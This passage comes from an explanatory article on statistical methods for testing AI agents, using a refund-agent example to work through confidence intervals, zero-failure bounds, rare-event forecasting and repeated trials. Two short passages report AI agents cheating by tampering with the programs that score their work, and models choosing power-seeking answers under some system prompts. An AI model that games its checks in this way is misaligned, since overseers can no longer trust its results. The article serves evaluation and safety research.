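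Most differences do not end this way. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes repeated runs in which an agent calls the same tools in the same order but fills in different values. A different value may be harmless in a search query but serious in a refund amount. Xin and colleagues measured how often different text leads to a different answer. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load, with everything else unchanged. The load changed the text on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16, respectively. Accuracy moved by about 0.3 points, since some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

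Results can vary more on harder problems that need longer reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three of them. Much of the contrast with the school problems comes from this small set size. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation considerably.

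Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer. This is plausible, because a longer task offers more chances for a small difference to affect the result, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

Software produces random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. If the arithmetic is also deterministic, fixing the seed makes a trial repeatable even at a high temperature. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers with each of three models at temperature 1 and reproduced every one exactly, even when the server was handling different requests alongside them. If the refund agent grants a forbidden refund, an engineer can debug it by replaying that exact conversation and finding the step where it went wrong.

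A fixed seed does not help to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the refund team fixes the seed and runs the item with the claimed promise 200 times. It will get 200 copies of a single trial, with a 70% chance that all pass and a 30% chance that all fail. If they pass, the team might conclude that the failure rate is close to zero, but it has seen only one independent pass, so the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is still 95%.

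A deterministic score also depends on arbitrary details of the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues compared their method with the SGLang engine's deterministic mode on the school maths problems. With one model under heavy load, SGLang's mode scored 93.63% and their method scored 94.16%, a difference of seven problems that chance could explain. Each set-up will repeat its own score on every run, but that is no reason to believe one score over the other.

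Lowering the temperature to get steadier results also changes the system under test. In the simple harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the product runs at temperature 1, even a repeatable score at temperature 0 is the wrong measurement.

A team could make the deployed product deterministic, so that one trial of each exact input would be enough, as with ordinary code. Customers would still encounter failures at some rate, because they write different messages about different orders, and a small change in wording can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The team would have to test many different requests to estimate that rate.

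When a product samples its answers, the team can give each trial a different seed and record the seed. The trials then vary as they would for customers, which keeps the estimate fair, and the team can replay any of them if it controls the server.

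## How is an interval for a failure rate computed?

Suppose the refund team draws 50 out-of-policy requests at random from last month's conversations and gives the agent one fresh trial on each. The agent fails two of them, so the estimated failure rate is 4%. The team wants to know which true failure rates could plausibly have produced that result.

The standard formulas cover two situations. In the first, the team runs independent trials of a single item to estimate that item's failure rate. In the second, it draws many items independently from a population and runs one trial of each to estimate the population's average failure rate. The formulas in the second case remain valid even if the items differ greatly in difficulty, because drawing an item at random and running it once always has the same probability of failure, the population average.

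The formulas don't apply to pooled repeated trials on the same items because, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, several answers to one question are not independent draws. Related items cause a similar problem. The reading benchmark DROP asks many questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score became three times as large. If the refund team's 50 requests came from only ten customers, they would give the team less information than 50 independent requests.

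### From a failure rate to a count

Let p be the true failure rate, n the number of trials and k the number of failures. One particular sequence, such as two failures followed by 48 passes, has probability p²(1 − p)^48. Two failures can fall among 50 trials in 1,225 different ways, all equally likely, so the probability of exactly two failures is 1,225 × p²(1 − p)^48. The general formula is the binomial distribution:

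P(k failures in n trials) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n trials. If the refund agent's true rate is 4%, the team sees exactly two failures 28% of the time and none 13% of the time. The estimate p̂ = k/n varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

The binomial formula gives the probability of each failure count when the failure rate is known. An interval is a range of rates computed from one observed count, and there are several methods for computing it.

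### Two failures in 50 trials

The most familiar method relies on the Central Limit Theorem. With enough trials, the distribution of p̂ is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Since the team doesn't know p, it puts p̂ into the formula for the standard deviation, and the result is the standard error. The interval is

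p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For two failures in 50 trials, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. A failure rate cannot be negative, but replacing −1.4% with zero would still leave the upper end too low. An agent that fails 10% of the time will have two or fewer failures in 50 trials about 11% of the time, so this result is a poor reason to rule out 10%. The interval excludes 10% because the formula's standard error of 2.8 points is too small for that rate. At a true rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the estimate would be 4.2 points.

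Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 corrects this. It keeps the normal curve but gives each candidate rate its own standard deviation. A rate p belongs in the interval if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For the refund agent, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 1.1% to 13.5%. At a true rate of 13.5%, the standard deviation is 4.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 9.5 points, which is the distance from 13.5% down to the observed 4%. The middle of the interval is 7.3%, about the rate the team would have observed with two more failures and two more passes. A Wilson interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. The earlier interval of 24% to 37% for 60 failures in 200 trials was also computed with Wilson's formula.

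Clopper and Pearson's method of 1934 does without the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which two or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. In symbols, p_U and p_L solve

P(k or fewer failures, if the rate is p_U) = 0.025

P(k or more failures, if the rate is p_L) = 0.025

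Software finds the solutions from the beta distribution, a family of curves over 0 to 1. The lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The refund agent's interval is 0.5% to 13.7%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. They are usually wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers, so the probability in each tail can seldom be exactly 2.5%.

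A Bayesian method starts from an assumption about the failure rate, called a prior. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The method multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed results, p^k(1 − p)^(n − k), and rescales the product so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior distribution, Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For the refund agent, this is Beta(3, 49), whose middle 95% runs from 1.2% to 13.5%. If the team accepts the prior, it can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range.

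The team could also choose a prior that reflects experience. Suppose it treats its knowledge of the previous version as equivalent to two failures in 100 trials. The posterior mean then falls from 5.8% to 2.7%. This is risky for a release test, because the new version may have broken something the old one did well, and the prior would partly hide the change.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

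A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The share that actually contain it is called coverage, and researchers can check it by simulation, where they know the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in all. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

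With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to measure how much the average varies, also had poor coverage. If a test has no failures, neither does any bootstrap sample drawn from it. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small sets.

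A shortfall of 2.5 points may not seem to matter much. But Bowyer and colleagues averaged over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a product that is nearly ready for release should have a failure rate near zero, where the normal approximation is at its worst. The binomial formula gives the exact coverage for any particular rate. The table shows it for 50 trials of an agent that fails 2% of the time:

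| Method | Interval for 2 failures in 50 | Coverage at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.4% to 9.4% | 64% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 98% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 92% |

An agent with a 2% failure rate has no failures in 50 trials 36% of the time. The normal approximation then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and a team that believed it would release the agent as flawless. In this example, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss the true rate only when the agent happens to fail three or more times, which puts the whole interval above 2%. That error might delay a release, but it would not lead the team to release a bad agent.

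Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. That is good advice for reporting a score. But a release decision usually depends only on the interval's upper end, and Clopper–Pearson is also a reasonable choice there, because its guaranteed coverage raises the refund team's upper end by only 0.2 points. Each of these intervals takes a line or two of code in the Python library SciPy.

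Miller recommends the normal approximation, which is still sound for the tests Miller has in mind. The Central Limit Theorem requires a large number of independently drawn questions, and many well-known benchmarks have thousands. With 200 failures in 5,000 trials, the normal approximation gives 3.46% to 4.54% and Wilson gives 3.49% to 4.58%, which is practically the same. Miller's general formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, also works for tests that award partial credit, where the binomial formulas don't apply.

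Even with many trials, the normal interval can be unreliable if failures are rare. Two failures in 5,000 trials give a normal interval of about −0.02% to 0.10%, again with an impossible negative lower end, while Wilson's formula gives 0.01% to 0.15%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe, and no single number would work because safety also depends on the number of failures. A team can more simply use Wilson's formula for every pass-or-fail test, since it is no less accurate on large ones.

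### Published cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The tracker lists a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

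The tracker's front page shows these rates without intervals or numbers of trials. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. He doesn't give the number of variants, so the total number of trials is unclear. The rates can't all come from 125 equally weighted trials (25 scenarios × 5 runs), because five failures would give 4.0% and six would give 4.8%, with no possible rate in between.

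Faisal also gives one interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2. Wilson's formula would give an interval about as wide for 150 independent trials at that rate. If Fable 5.2's interval is similar, its true cheating rate could plausibly be almost twice its measured rate, or less than half of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is also uncertain. For example, one failure in 125 independent trials would give the same rate, with a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 4.4%.

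Based on these figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, almost certainly cheats far more on this test than any of the leading models. The exact order among the leaders is much less certain. The averages also don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model with a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could cheat 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter to a customer whose work resembles that one scenario.

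### When there are no failures

Suppose the refund team improves its prompt, draws 100 new requests and sees no failures at all. The one-sided 95% upper bound for a single pass came from setting the probability of that pass, 1 − p, to 5%. For n passes in a row the probability is (1 − p)^n, and the same step gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A result of no failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of 2.95%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.

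A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Software that returns a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives a somewhat higher upper bound, 3.6% for 100 trials without a failure, because it leaves only 2.5% in that tail. Either convention is acceptable if the team chooses it before the test.

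The formula also tells the team how many clean trials it needs to bring the bound below a given rate:

| Upper bound below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 trials meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The team can instead plan a larger test that allows some failures. To keep the bound below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 4,700 trials if it allows one failure and about 6,300 if it allows two. It has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. If it edits the prompt after a failure, it has to restart the count from zero, because the edited agent is a different system.

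A bound of 1 in 1,000 may be far too weak for a product with many users. If the shop receives a million out-of-policy requests a year, that bound allows up to 1,000 wrongful refunds. The shop might accept those losses, but a company whose model could give instructions for a weapon would not accept 1,000 such answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events unseen in development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a million queries a day would have at least one failure on 63% of days.

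Testing directly for such rates is expensive. Three million trials would cost about $90,000 at three cents each, as in Bhardwaj's experiments, and $15 million at $5 each. If even one trial failed, the team would need to run still more.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. Some queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, even if none has produced a failure. A larger sample will tend to include queries with higher probabilities, and Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in that sample.

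Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p_i of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ_i = −log(−log p_i), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
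4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the far tail has a form called the Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of results above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

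Under this model, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 refund requests has a failure probability of 10^−6 (one in a million) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4.5 (about one in 32,000), the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter twice more gives about one in 2,400 for the worst of 10,000 requests and one in 340 for the worst of 100,000. Running each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

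The tail also helps to forecast the probability of at least one failure in the whole deployment. With one answer to each of n queries, that is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to fail. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

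To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual values for two Claude models and the base models behind them. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other, equally harmful wordings.

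Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all settings, the average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. A smaller but more realistic experiment used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

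Jones and colleagues also tested queries that were not designed as attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often each led the model to pick a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase the model's power. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

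These forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so they cannot show that a failure rate is below a strict limit. They are more useful as warnings. If the forecast is that a dangerous answer will probably appear within the first million queries, the developer has a reason to act even though the test produced no dangerous answers.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or ordinary customers found new uses for the product. The method also assumes that the top ten scores already follow the straight line. If the most dangerous kind of request is so rare that the test contains none, the line does not account for it. Jones and colleagues give no intervals around their forecasts, and they tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. A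 forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond what they tested.

Researchers in 2026 have worked mainly on estimating small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that taking a single answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

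Some of that increase could come from errors by the grader, a model that judged every answer. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that produced only safe answers would still have at least one flagged as harmful. Such errors affect the estimated probability for each request less than the count of requests with at least one harmful answer, but at rates near 1 in 10,000 the estimate also depends on an extremely accurate grader.

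Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer. The weight is the original model's probability of producing the answer divided by the altered copy's. If the original was a hundred times less likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, for which direct sampling would usually find no failures. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

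*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. At intervals during generation, the method shifts more of the sampling to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure. It identifies these answers from the model's internal activity, as the method of Angell and colleagues does, so a team that rents a model and sees only its text cannot use either method.

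Comparing such methods requires a way to score their estimates. Error on a logarithmic scale is infinite when a method returns zero for an event that sometimes happens, as direct sampling often does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite in this case and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The heavier penalty suits safety testing, where an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

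Even with better sampling, the estimated failure rate depends on which queries are chosen. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts.

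## Should a fixed budget buy more items or more repeats?

Suppose the refund team can afford 500 trials. It could give the agent 500 different requests once each, or 100 requests five times each. The model fees are the same, but the team would learn less about how the agent handles other customers' requests from five answers to one request than from one answer to each of five requests.

### Two sources of variance

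Let p_i be the probability that the agent succeeds on item i, and suppose the team draws its items at random from a population. The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of p_i across that population. Results also vary between trials on the same item, with variance p_i(1 − p_i). The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the population.

Suppose the team runs R trials on each item and records the share that succeed. Averaging R independent trials divides the trial-to-trial variance by R, so the recorded share for a randomly drawn item has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/R. Averaging over n items divides the whole expression by n:

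Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR)

The first term comes from chance in which items the team drew, and the second from chance in the trials. Both terms apply to generalized accuracy, but only the second applies to benchmark accuracy, because benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the set.

For example, suppose an early version of the shop's agent handles 80% of all customer requests correctly, with a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. (The two have to add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the variance of one pass-or-fail trial on a random item.) The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

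| Test | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 trial each | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| 100 items, 5 trials each | 3.35 | 1.10 |
| 100 items, unlimited trials | 3.16 | 0 |
| 500 items, 1 trial each | 1.79 | 1.10 |

For generalized accuracy, running each of 100 items five times lowers the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.35 points. More repeats can never bring it below 3.16, because they give no information about items outside the set. Using the same 500 trials on 500 separate items lowers it to 1.8.

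If the team ran 100 items five times and pooled all 500 results in the binomial formula, it would get a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. That would be correct for 500 separate items, but it overstates the precision of 100 repeated ones. It is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, where the true standard error is only 1.1 points.

If the total number of trials is fixed at B = nR, the variance becomes σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B. The second term no longer depends on how the team divides the trials, so using as many items as possible gives the lowest variance. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 trials and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance. Testing 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten items 40 times each.

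### How much a repeat is worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

If each item always passes or always fails, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. If the agent has the same success rate on every item, ρ is 0 and a repeat adds as much information as a new item. In the example above, ρ is 0.625. Treating the pooled trials as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. Here it is 3.5, so 500 trials on 100 items give about as much information as single trials on 143 items.

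Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured these quantities for code generation in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (June 2026). They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems passed all five runs or failed all five, and the median intraclass correlation was 0.74. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that would gain most.

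Pooling the runs gave GPT-4.1 an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was about 18 points for generalized accuracy and about 4 for benchmark accuracy. With the correct intervals for generalized accuracy, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. These results come from one small benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Repeats would help more at a higher temperature, or on a set with more problems that a model solves about half the time.

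In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy alongside the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Even after many repeats, a system's accuracy on new questions can remain uncertain. GPT-5 with web search tried each of the 26 hardest GAIA questions 64 times, for 1,664 trials in all, and scored 44.2% with a 95% interval from 28% to 60%. Treating all the trials as independent would have given an interval of about 42% to 47%.

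They also use the intraclass correlation to judge agents. On the same hard questions, it rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they interpret as better consistency. But the within-item variance implied by their table roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09, which suggests that consistency did not improve. The correlation rose because the variance between items increased even more, as GPT-4o failed almost everything while GPT-5 did well on some questions and badly on others.

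On their scale, a value below 0.5 means poor reliability. The refund team's original 50 items have an intraclass correlation of only 0.20, although the agent succeeds 96.1% of the time. The intraclass correlation is therefore useful for deciding whether repeats are worth running, but it is a poor measure of how well an agent performs.

It also takes care to estimate. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest questions fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64, and they recommend at least 32 trials for such tasks. Much of that fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed item averages as the between-item variance. Those averages also contain trial noise, which is largest when there are few trials. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise, σ_w²/R, and find that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate.

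### Intervals from repeated trials

The simplest correct method for generalized accuracy averages each item's results over the R trials. The standard error is the standard deviation of these n averages divided by √n. It needs no separate term for trial noise, because that noise already adds to the spread of the averages. For benchmark accuracy, the team estimates the within-item variance by averaging p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × R/(R − 1) over the items, where p̂_i is the observed success rate on item i. This estimate requires at least two trials per item. The team then divides it by nR and takes the square root to get the standard error.

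The cluster bootstrap reaches nearly the same interval for generalized accuracy by simulation:

1. Run each of the n items R times.
2. Draw n items at random from the set, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all R results for each item drawn.
3. Compute the average score of this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the 95% interval.

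The job site Indeed compared the cluster bootstrap with several alternatives on its engineering blog, using simulated data with a known accuracy of 70%. With 200 items and five trials each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals averaged 5.9 points wide and contained the true value 95.2% of the time. A variant that also redraws the trials within each item gave intervals that averaged 7.8 points wide and contained the true value 98.9% of the time. The variant's intervals were too wide because redrawing the trials counts their noise twice. Zhou and colleagues used this variant, but it widened their simulated intervals by less than 5% because trial noise was a small part of the total noise.

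Another alternative replaced the five answers to each item with the most common one. Its intervals never contained 70%. Voting changes the accuracy being measured. For example, if each answer is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. The method would suit a product that itself takes a vote before answering.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, the cluster version does not help when a test has no failures. Suppose the refund agent passes all five trials on each of 50 randomly drawn requests. The team can use all 250 trials to calculate a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the average failure rate for those 50 requests. To get a safe bound for the population, the team should count only the 50 requests, which gives 5.8%. The agent might always fail on a few kinds of request that the sample missed, and repeating the sampled requests would not reveal them.

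### Several questions about one document

Items can also be related to one another. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 questions about 20 policy documents, five questions for each. If the agent misreads a document, it may get all five wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such sets. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each item's score.
2. Add up these differences within each document.
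3. Square each document's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

In symbols, where s_ic is the score on item i in group c and s̄ is the overall average,

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Suppose the agent answers all five questions correctly for 16 documents and none correctly for the other four, so that it scores 80%. Each correct answer differs from the average by +0.2 and each wrong one by −0.8, so the differences add up to +1 for each of the 16 documents and −4 for each of the other four. The squares of these totals sum to 16 × 1 + 4 × 16 = 80, and the standard error is √80 / 100, or 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent questions. If the wrong answers were scattered at random among the documents, positive and negative differences would tend to cancel within each document, and the standard error would be close to the usual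 4.0 points.

Real test sets lie between these extremes. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, clustering almost doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

If the team also repeats each question, it can score the question by its average over the trials. To bootstrap such data, it resamples whole documents, keeping each document's questions and trials together. Either method needs a fair number of documents. In earlier research cited by Indeed, the cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance when there were far fewer groups.

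### NIST's statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally defines benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and compares ways to estimate them. The study tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the questions in the set even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

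Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the success probability on item i depends on the model's ability, a, and the item's difficulty, d_i:

log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = a − d_i

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. It estimates the ability and the spread of difficulties from all the results together, then calculates the average success rate over the distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals.

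The extra precision depends on the method's assumptions. For example, a single bell curve would describe the refund team's items badly, because they consist of many easy requests and a few hard ones. The method provides some ways to check its assumptions, and its estimates of difficulty can help find faulty questions.

It also separates the two kinds of variance, which helps in deciding how to spend the budget. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one using word problems about small tables and the other asking whether logical arguments are valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, and more from trial to trial on the logical arguments. A team with money for more testing would gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeats on the logic task.

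### When repeats are worth buying

Repeats are the only option once a team has used every item in a fixed benchmark. They can also be the better purchase when new items are expensive. Someone has to write each new item and check its expected result, while a repeat costs only another trial. If an item costs c_p to prepare and a trial costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the variance for a given budget is lowest at

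R* = √( σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g) )

Suppose each item takes $5 of staff time to prepare and the variances are those in the first example. At three cents per trial, R* is 10. A budget of $500 buys about 99 items with one trial each, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points, or about 94 items with ten trials each, which gives 3.35 points. At $5 per trial, R* is below 1, so one trial per item is best. The exact number of trials rarely matters much. In Zhou and colleagues' data, suppose five runs were the best choice at the assumed cost of a problem. If problems cost ten times as much, five runs would still give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best one.

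Repeats are also more valuable when failures are rare and scattered. If the refund team's 50 items were a random sample of its requests, a single run would have a standard error of 2.7 points for generalized accuracy. Five trials per item would reduce it to 1.6, not far above the 1.2 points from 250 separate items run once each. A product nearly ready for release may well have rare, scattered failures, unless they are concentrated in a few items that almost always fail.

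Even a team that prefers new items needs some repeats, because one trial per item cannot separate the variance between items from the variance between runs of the same item. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller imagines a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance falls to zero, but the between-item variance rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, so a single run is no more precise at temperature 0, and repeats can no longer make the estimate more precise.

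### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Two other measures do, provided the test includes repeated trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a set is the average over its tasks. Consider two agents that each succeed in 80% of trials on ten tasks:

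| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves eight tasks, never the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second agent's developers know which two tasks to work on or hand to a person. The first agent's developers have no such target, but their agent would do very well in a product that can check an answer and try again. Programmers can often do this by running tests on generated code, and pass@k is a standard measure for code generation, but in customer service the first answer is usually the one that counts.

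*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for that setting. The benchmark has a language model play a customer who wants, for example, to return a product or change a flight, then checks the shop's or airline's database. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and weak on others.

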